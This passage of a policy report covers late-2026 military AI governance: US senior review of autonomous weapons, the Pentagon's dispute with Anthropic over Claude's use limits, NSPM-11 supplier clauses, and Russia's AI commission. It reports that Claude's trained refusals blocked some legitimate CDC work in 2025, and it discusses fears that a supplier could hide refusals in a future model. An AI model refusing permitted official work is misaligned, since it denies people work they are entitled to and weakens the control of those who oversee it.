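These figures come from ten of at least 378 uses, and GAO cautioned that they cannot show how common each weakness is. The survey closed on 14 August 2025, the day Feinberg moved the AI office, so its answers cannot show whether the move, or Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, improved or weakened oversight. GAO did update its summaries of the ten cases with information up to March 2026.

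GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but gave no date for finishing either. Its record on similar advice is poor. In an earlier report, GAO asked the department to set a timeline for defining which of its jobs count as AI work. The Pentagon planned to label those jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update.

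### Which weapons need senior review

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the current version in January 2023, replacing one from 2012. It doesn't prohibit any type of weapon, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review the weapons that raise the most doubt.

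Whether a weapon needs the review depends first on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and is exempt. The operator may select a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general category, such as "any tank of this model." A weapon that finds its own targets within such a category is autonomous.

Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from review. Supervised systems, which an operator can stop in time, are exempt when they defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They are also exempt when they protect uncrewed vehicles on operations. In both cases, the system may target only equipment, not people. Systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers, are exempt as well.

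The invented cases below show where the lines fall.

| Weapon or program | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank the gunner has picked | No | A person selected the target |
| Drone that searches a valley for any tank of one model | Yes | The drone selects the target |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship |
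| Gun at a base that selects and fires at people who approach | Yes | The exemption for bases covers only equipment as targets |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | No | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Program that finds and disables enemy computers | No | The directive does not cover cyber operations |
| Software that ranks buildings for an officer to strike | No | The software is not a weapon |

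The last two rows show the largest gaps. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them. Ranking software could influence many more strikes in a week than a single model of drone, yet it is subject to ordinary purchasing rules and the AI office's guidance rather than senior review.

### Who approves, and at which stage

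The review has five steps:

1. The service that wants the weapon decides whether it needs senior review. If the service thinks an exemption applies, it should record why, before development and again before fielding.
2. Before formal development, the service asks for approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree.
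3. The service develops the weapon, tests it under realistic conditions and trains operators.
4. Before units receive the weapon, the service asks again. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must again agree, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
5. If a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the service goes through both approvals again.

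At the first approval, officials work from designs and plans. They check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. They also look at risks to people and things that are not targets, protection against tampering, plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. At the second approval, they need evidence that tests have covered likely enemy actions, that operators understand the weapon's limits, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour.

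Requiring two approvals makes sense because weapons are easiest to stop early, when officials know least about them. But the first approval comes fairly late. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover early research, prototypes and field experiments, the stage that the most advanced autonomous programmes had reached at the time. A service can therefore spend years on a design, and win support for it in Congress, before anyone outside the service has to approve it.

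Neither the president nor the secretary of defense has to approve a weapon under this review. Three officials decide at each stage, and any one of them can block the weapon. Two are civilians whom the president appoints, and the third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required the chairman's approval instead.

The head of the AI office has no vote in the review. The office belongs to a working group that also includes lawyers, testers and staff from the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries. This group supports the three voting officials and, on request, tells a service whether its weapon needs the review. The research under secretary, to whom the AI chief now reports, votes before development but not before fielding. When fielding comes up for approval and test results are available, the AI office has to make its case through the working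 group or directly to the secretary.

The officials also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. As in the always/never problem, it rules out achieving perfect safety by never firing the weapon. There is no numerical threshold for an acceptable level, so the answer could change whenever a president appoints new under secretaries.

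"Appropriate" human judgment is just as open to interpretation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand. This flexibility lets one rule cover both a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to say that any particular approval broke the rule.

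The first step is probably the weakest, because the service that wants the weapon initially judges whether the review applies. Obama's cyber rules had the same flaw, since the department that wanted an operation judged whether it was serious enough to go to the president. Software updates raise the problem again after a weapon is approved. Suppose officials have approved a drone for hunting tanks in the desert. Using it in a city would plainly need a new review. A monthly update that helps it see through camouflage might not, but after twelve such updates the drone could behave quite differently from the one they approved. The service must keep testing the changes, but someone still has to notice when together they amount to a new weapon.

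### Waivers, and the missing record of reviews

Any of the four officials who take part in the review can ask the deputy secretary to waive it in a case of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among several significant loopholes that survived from the 2012 version.

The waiver removes only the two senior approvals. The service must still test the weapon and complete a legal review under other parts of the directive. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must also notify Congress of any waiver, so a deputy secretary who used one to avoid difficult questions would have to explain the decision to people outside the department, though perhaps only in secret.

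Public evidence on whether any weapon has gone through senior review is thin and old. In 2019, almost seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

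The 2019 statement has several possible explanations. The services may have had nothing ready to leave the research stage, which would mean that the rules had not yet made any difference. They may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions. They may also have avoided autonomous designs because they expected the review to be slow or hostile, which would support people who think the rules hold the country back.

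Members of Congress should know more than the public, because the fiscal 2025 act requires a full report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A public count of reviews, approvals and refusals would reveal little to an enemy and would show whether senior review works in practice.

### The revision due in September 2026

No revised directive appears to have become public in the three months since Trump's deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules. Hegseth may have signed a new version that remains secret.

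A secret revision would be a departure, since the Pentagon published the 2023 version. It would also be hard to keep from Congress, because the fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and give the reasons. If Hegseth met the September deadline, the committees should have known by early October.

Outsiders cannot know whether he intends to tighten the review, speed it up or drop it until a new text appears. The administration has published arguments for moving faster, above all in the January strategy. But Trump also wants AI systems that people can control and correct, and the existing checks on operator training, monitoring and rapid reprogramming serve that aim.

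### Who would control the Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. A four-star general or admiral would lead it. The command is meant to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes and bypass a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

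For now a planning team called Project Agincourt is in charge. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and its second in command is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable they sent the department on 30 November. They plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

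As a combatant command, it would come under the normal chain of command. But Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", powers like those the Army and Navy use to buy equipment and train people. Special Operations Command already combines the two roles. This saves time because the people who will use a weapon can also buy it. But it also means one commander could choose a drone, judge whether it needed senior review, and then use it.

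The 2023 directive does not clearly require such a command to submit its weapons for review. It places that duty on the heads of the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. Other combatant commanders must use weapons as approved and may not alter them to escape the limits, but they need not submit new ones because they do not normally develop any. The new command would still be bound by the directive, which applies to every organisation in the department. When he revises the text, Hegseth could remove the doubt by adding the command to those that must submit weapons.

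Vincent reports that creating the command requires legislation, which gives Congress some influence. West and Strasiser have prepared for Congress to refuse or delay. They write in their memo that without new law the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could build much of the organisation by delegating powers he already holds, though his successor could withdraw them just as easily. According to Bot Mutiny, former defence officials told The Intercept that the plans were ripe for waste and fraud.

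*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth had already increased his control over drones in the summer, when he ordered the creation of a "direct reporting" manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The people who buy and organise autonomous weapons have been moving closer to the top of the department, while the office that writes guidance on safe AI has moved further away. Direct reporting strengthens Hegseth's control in one respect, because he will hear about delays sooner. How quickly he hears about faults depends on the same managers, whose task is to deliver drones fast.

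### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress mostly acts on military AI through the annual defence authorisation act. The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up the adoption of AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). One of the most notable created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, who are to draw up policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI.

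The act puts the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs in charge of the committee, so AI policy regains the place near the top of the department that the AI office lost in August 2025. The committee makes policy for systems more advanced than today's and does not approve particular weapons. But its two leaders have that power in other roles, because the vice chairman votes in senior review and the deputy secretary can waive that review.

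The proposals for fiscal 2027 go further, but they were not law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the bill on 10 June. It took most of its text on autonomous weapons from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted that text, which suggests that basic safeguards for these weapons have support in both parties. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and proposed a robotics command more than three months before Hegseth announced his.

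The committee's bill would write senior review into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it by revising a directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also define "appropriate" human judgment more specifically. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central database.

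The shared database could be the most useful of these changes. Senior officials now approve a weapon based on tests, and there is no central record of what happens to it and similar weapons afterwards. With the database, the three officials could check a service's claims about a new drone against the failures of earlier ones. Its value would depend on units reporting their own mistakes, which they will do less readily if commanders expect punishment.

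Other Democrats wanted to go further. Senator Adam Schiff proposed separate design and safety rules in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also wrote bills. The committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's bill, but the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the rival Democratic proposals.

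The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to do much of the testing to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts to them. In the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress agrees, the three officials will still sign each approval, but they will have less independent evidence to justify a refusal.

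## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Senior review covers weapons that the Pentagon commissions and owns, but a company that builds a commercial language model can attach conditions to its sale. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude, Anthropic's language model, off its systems after the company refused to lift two such conditions. The lawsuits that followed made public many of the emails, orders and memos on both sides. Much of this record appears in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of one case in Anthropic's favour. An appeals court in Washington decided a parallel case for the Pentagon.

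### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions of Claude made for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic let the Pentagon do more with Claude than ordinary customers could. By January 2026 its usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the district court, the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk before the dispute.

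In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could combine commercial location records into profiles of millions of people. The Pentagon could test Claude's reliability in trials, but the surveillance argument is about what the law ought to forbid, which trials can't settle.

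### The ultimatum and the designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that someone might use to sabotage a government system. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, a law he might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

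Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he signed the formal designation. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

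The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had been hostile in the press and that an executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

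Michael's most serious charge was that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later court declaration, he said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

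On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael undercut his own memo by emailing Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

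| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| What came next | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

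Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had not shown that he considered milder measures, which the law requires. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

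The Washington judges deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April they had declined to protect one company's finances by managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. In September the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority as holding that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. The wording of the laws may partly explain the difference, since the 2018 act covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, while section 3252 covers only those acts by an adversary.

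Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

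On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive, a fairly small sample.

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore appears to stand under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere in the government. After the first rulings in April, MeriTalk likewise reported that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other customers.

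The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger. Lin cited news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Using Mythos to find software flaws may be less risky than using Claude to run operations, but it is still odd to use a product from a company suspected of sabotage.

### How a supplier can limit a government

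A company has four main ways to restrict what a government does with its model. Some stop working once the model is on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet and which the company usually does not run.

| Means | How it works | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes | Legally binding, but the company may be unable to see a breach |
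| Trained refusals | The company trains the model to decline some requests | Work, because they are part of the model |
| Withheld updates | The company declines to supply a newer model | Work slowly, because the old model keeps running |
| Control of hosting | The company filters requests or cuts off access on servers it runs | Does not work if the government or another contractor runs the servers |

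Anthropic's two prohibitions were only contract terms. The company had no technical means to enforce them and could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude. It would have had to learn of a breach from an official, a contractor or a journalist before it could complain or go to court.

Refusals are harder for a customer to remove. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nobody appears to have intended to obstruct the agency, but refusals meant for the general public can still block legitimate official work.

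By the summer the government had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic could shut Claude down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, change it or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

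Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral judgments. The district court noted that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model on tasks like those it will perform, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The worry is still reasonable in principle, because testers can try only a sample of situations and a hidden refusal might appear only in a rare one. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Excluding one company therefore leaves most of this weakness in place.

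The Pentagon's dependence on Claude is a more ordinary vulnerability. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to replace the model, which was reportedly running inside the Maven command software, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. Even a company that cannot switch off its model has bargaining power if the customer needs six months to replace it. Withholding updates would increase that power as rival models improved.

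### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

Trump responded to the problem in NSPM-11, which he signed three months after the designation. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that Americans depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

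The clause covers having a capability as well as using it, so a supplier would have to give up a remote shut-off even if it promised never to use it. The clause most directly restricts a supplier's control of hosting. It also stops a company from replacing an approved model without notice, but it doesn't require any company to supply the next version. It is less clear how the clause applies to refusals trained into a model. If testers found a refusal and officials accepted it, there is no unapproved change, but the refusal could still prevent some uses.

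Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts addresses contractual limits on use, which the clause does not mention.

NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency may terminate for default, when the supplier has failed to perform, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the contract. A company could therefore lose a contract even if it had met all the terms. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's four pillars into contract requirements, and suppliers would then at least know more precisely what to avoid.

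Agency heads may grant a waiver when they need the supplier for national security, for example to meet an operational need or to test a system. A waiver can last no more than a year. After granting one, the agency head must personally report it to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum gives the advisers no explicit power to cancel it. The memorandum also does not prohibit renewal, so an agency that fails to find a replacement might keep the same supplier for years.

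### The agreements with eight companies

The Pentagon had already begun to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet on NSPM-11. The fact sheet does not name the companies.

Having more suppliers weakens each one's bargaining position, provided that the Pentagon can switch between them. Suppose an intelligence unit has built a translation tool around one model. A second model may misread different phrases, so the unit would have to test it and retrain its analysts before relying on it. If that takes four months, a contract with the second company is little help in the first week of a war. To switch in time, the unit would need to pay to test and prepare the replacement in peacetime.

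Eight agreements also do not guarantee eight independent systems, because a cloud company that hosts several of the models could interrupt all of those at once. NSPM-11 appears to cover this risk, since its ban applies to any commercial entity, not only the model's developer.

Excluding Anthropic also has a drawback. Nguyen and Horowitz ask how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

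### Who should set the limits

Trump and Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Feaver argues that elected civilians have a right to be wrong when they direct soldiers, and that principle applies at least as strongly to a contractor, which is outside the chain of command. A practical objection to company limits is that if a targeting program combined models from three companies, each with its own prohibited uses, an officer might have to follow all three sets of restrictions at once.

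Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticises Lin's ruling on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But he agrees with her that invoking national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

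Anthropic made a narrower claim than its critics suggested. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A manufacturer can set a maximum load for a helicopter without taking over military decisions, and Anthropic's doubts about using Claude in autonomous weapons were partly about technical limits of this kind. Its ban on mass surveillance is harder to defend in this way, because Claude might be very effective at it.

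Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that Anthropic could refuse to sell and that the Pentagon could refuse to buy. An article in Lawfare points out that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The harder question is what else the government may do to a company that wants to sell on conditions. Just Security sensibly argues that courts have strong reasons to defer to a military judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but much weaker ones when officials use a security label to punish public advocacy.

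Nguyen's proposal that Congress should set the limits works especially well for surveillance. If Amodei is right that the law has fallen behind the technology, a contract for all lawful uses permits uses that Congress never considered, and a statute could set limits that apply to every supplier and every future president. Congress is less suited to judging whether a particular model can reliably tell a tank from a bus. The Pentagon's testers should judge that, with candid advice from the company that trained the model.

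### Stronger control, or one check fewer

Executive control is stronger when a supplier cannot disable or change a deployed model. This improves positive control, and it protects negative control because a company's unannounced change might make a model do something nobody had ordered. A president of either party would want both kinds of control.

Removing a supplier's limits on use gives the government as a whole more freedom of action. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance applied to a junior analyst as much as to Hegseth. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the analyst's superiors can permit whatever they and their lawyers consider legal, and the president may never hear of it. The president gains control only by replacing the supplier's limit with the executive's own rule and checking that officials follow it. NSPM-11's loosely worded ban on unlawful surveillance is not enough to give the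 president that control.

The check that disappears, a supplier's ability to object, was weak. Anthropic could not enforce its prohibitions on a classified network, had given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and answered to its owners instead of the public. A competitor could replace it by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Courts, Congress and inspectors general have a better claim to restrain a president, but they often learn of secret programmes late, whereas a supplier can object before the work begins.

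The punishment may also affect what leaders are told. Hegseth dismissed Anthropic's concerns partly because no other supplier had raised them. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. This is plausible, though it is too early to measure the effect. A company that has seen a competitor blacklisted has a reason not to disclose doubts about its own model, and a defence secretary might then learn of a fault only when the model fails in use.

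## Russia: a presidential commission and a defence ministry programme

Vladimir Putin set up a presidential commission on AI by decree on 26 February 2026. Its members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service, but its published tasks are mainly civilian. The defence ministry runs military AI through its own officials, who answer to the minister and through him to Putin. Outsiders know about this line of control mostly from what officials choose to announce.

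### The commission and its members

The decree's stated purpose was to improve state policy on developing AI and introducing it into "sectors of the economy, the social sphere and public administration", according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and regional governments. It also plans how Russia will get its own large models and the computing power, electronic components and electricity they need.

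The commission also has a task closer to security: it must analyse "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate measures to "neutralize" them, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard*. The first co-chairs were Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who ran the government's staff, and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov and FSB director Alexander Bortnikov joined them, along with the ministers for finance, economic development and digital development. The two members from business were German Gref, head of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, which develops AI, and Tigran Khudaverdyan of the technology company Yandex.

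Two lower tiers support the commission. In March the prime minister approved the members of a government subcommittee on AI, which Grigorenko also led, as the law firm KKMP reports in *The Russian government has established a subcommittee*. Putin told regional leaders to form their own commissions by 1 June, and 89 regions had done so by November, according to Moskva News Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*. That is every region Russia claims, including those it has occupied in Ukraine.

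Putin chaired neither of the commission's first two meetings. On 15 May its members discussed cooperation with other countries and the sale of Russian AI abroad, according to the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026). They also reviewed work on a national plan to introduce AI into the economy, social services and government between 2027 and 2030. The second meeting was planned for June but took place on 15 July. Photo captions in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) name three civilian ministers, a regional governor and several business figures, but nobody from the defence ministry or the FSB. This is weak evidence that neither body was represented, because some captions identify people only as "participants".

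On 26 November Putin replaced Grigorenko as co-chair with Dmitry Chernyshenko, another deputy prime minister. Grigorenko had left the government in October and become a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, according to Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026) reports that Chernyshenko also took over the subcommittee, so one person still leads both federal bodies on the government's side.

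Grigorenko now works for a company whose products he had helped promote, and his new boss is a member of the commission he left. These ties make a public fight like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic less likely. They may also make it harder for the commission to tell Putin that a Sberbank model is not good enough.

### What authority it has over military AI

The published accounts of the decree neither give the commission authority over military AI nor clearly exclude it. Belousov and Bortnikov could raise defence matters under "risks and threats". But the commission has no published power to approve or refuse a weapon or to suspend its use, so for military AI it is at most a coordinating body. It could still affect the armed forces indirectly, since a national plan for chips and data centres may determine how much computing power is left for military work.

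Putin takes military questions to other bodies, such as the Security Council. In late December 2025 he met its permanent members, a small group of his most senior officials. The first item was additional measures to develop AI for national security and defence, and he addressed Belousov when he introduced it, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025).

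Putin had already raised the subject twice that year, according to Bondar's CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). In April he told the Military-Industrial Commission that putting domestic, "protected" AI into automated command systems was a priority. In June he ordered that the next State Armament Programme, the ten-year plan for buying weapons, provide for AI on a large scale. That programme is classified. Putin has publicly used these powers to demand more AI, and any limits he has set on its use are secret.

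Russia's official diplomatic position is that losing meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons is inadmissible, according to *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023). But Russia also argued that nobody could define "meaningful" without politicising the question, and it opposed any binding treaty. Its 2021 code of ethics for AI consists of recommendations and covers only civilian uses. Zysk thought ethical limits were unlikely to affect Russian AI development much, but noted that many of the strategy documents are classified, so stricter internal rules could exist.

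Putin's AI commission is much weaker than the body the Soviet Union created to build an atomic bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, who ran the interior ministry and its labour camps. Beria could take scientists, factories and raw materials from other ministries, spend outside the usual budget limits, and put prisoners to work in mines and on building sites. Officials outside the project needed special permission to ask what its managers were doing. These powers were meant to speed up the work, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Putin's commission has neither Beria's power to requisition nor the custody that Congress gave the American Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

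### The headquarters Putin asked for

In November 2025 Putin had called for a stronger body than the commission, a national headquarters to direct the use of AI across all regions and main industries, because existing working groups lacked the "administrative resource" to do it. Bondar describes the headquarters as a single command structure above the ministries and treats it as a second body alongside the commission.

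There is little evidence that the commission and the headquarters are separate bodies. The Kremlin traces the commission to instructions Putin gave after an AI conference in the same month, so the headquarters may have become the commission. If so, it coordinates ministries but lacks the power to command them that Putin requested. Alternatively, a separate headquarters may exist but have published nothing. In either case, no decision by the headquarters on military AI is publicly known.

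### The defence ministry's own line of control

Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin is responsible for the ministry's digital and technological development. He described this work in an interview with the business daily Kommersant published on 24 November 2026 (Sotak, 2026, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*, "AI has already become a factor in military superiority"). Belousov has approved a ten-year plan for the ministry's digital transformation, according to Kommersant's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026). By July the ministry had also named deputy heads for digital transformation in its central command bodies, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Минобороны России рассказали о внедрении ИИ и новых цифровых систем* (2026). Belousov can therefore hold specific officials responsible if the plan falls behind schedule.

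However, he has divided the work. In August another deputy minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, became responsible for developing advanced weapons, according to RT's *Замглавы МО Криворучко будет отвечать за развитие перспективного вооружения* (2026). One deputy could therefore be responsible for an autonomous drone and another for the software that finds its targets, and Belousov might have to settle disagreements between them.

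The ministry's main digital product is Svod, a set of linked services that show troops the situation in the air, on the ground and in the radio spectrum. Units on the same part of the front can use it to share target information. In December 2025 Belousov ordered the ministry to introduce Svod in every force grouping by September 2026. Shcherbinin told Sotak that all six groupings were using it to some extent by then, and that the ministry had fulfilled the order. A grouping could meet that standard with a few users of a single service. Shcherbinin also said the ministry still had to add users, extend Svod to more levels of command and train instructors.

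Shcherbinin insisted that Svod informs troops and does not automate command. This fits a wider change described in CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which reports that Russia no longer prioritises one comprehensive automated command system and puts more effort into software for particular battlefield tasks. Small programs are quicker to build and repair. When a soldier reports a fault in Svod, a developer can correct it and send an update to every user. But dozens of programs that change this way are harder for a minister to track than one large system.

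The ministry is also introducing AI that goes further than Svod's displays by recommending what to strike or jam, according to Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026). The AI combines satellite data, open sources and other intelligence, and can also suggest which available weapon to use, based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. Shcherbinin compared these systems to the products of the American companies Palantir and Anduril, and said some were in combat trials. The reported criteria do not include harm to civilians, though officers may weigh it separately.

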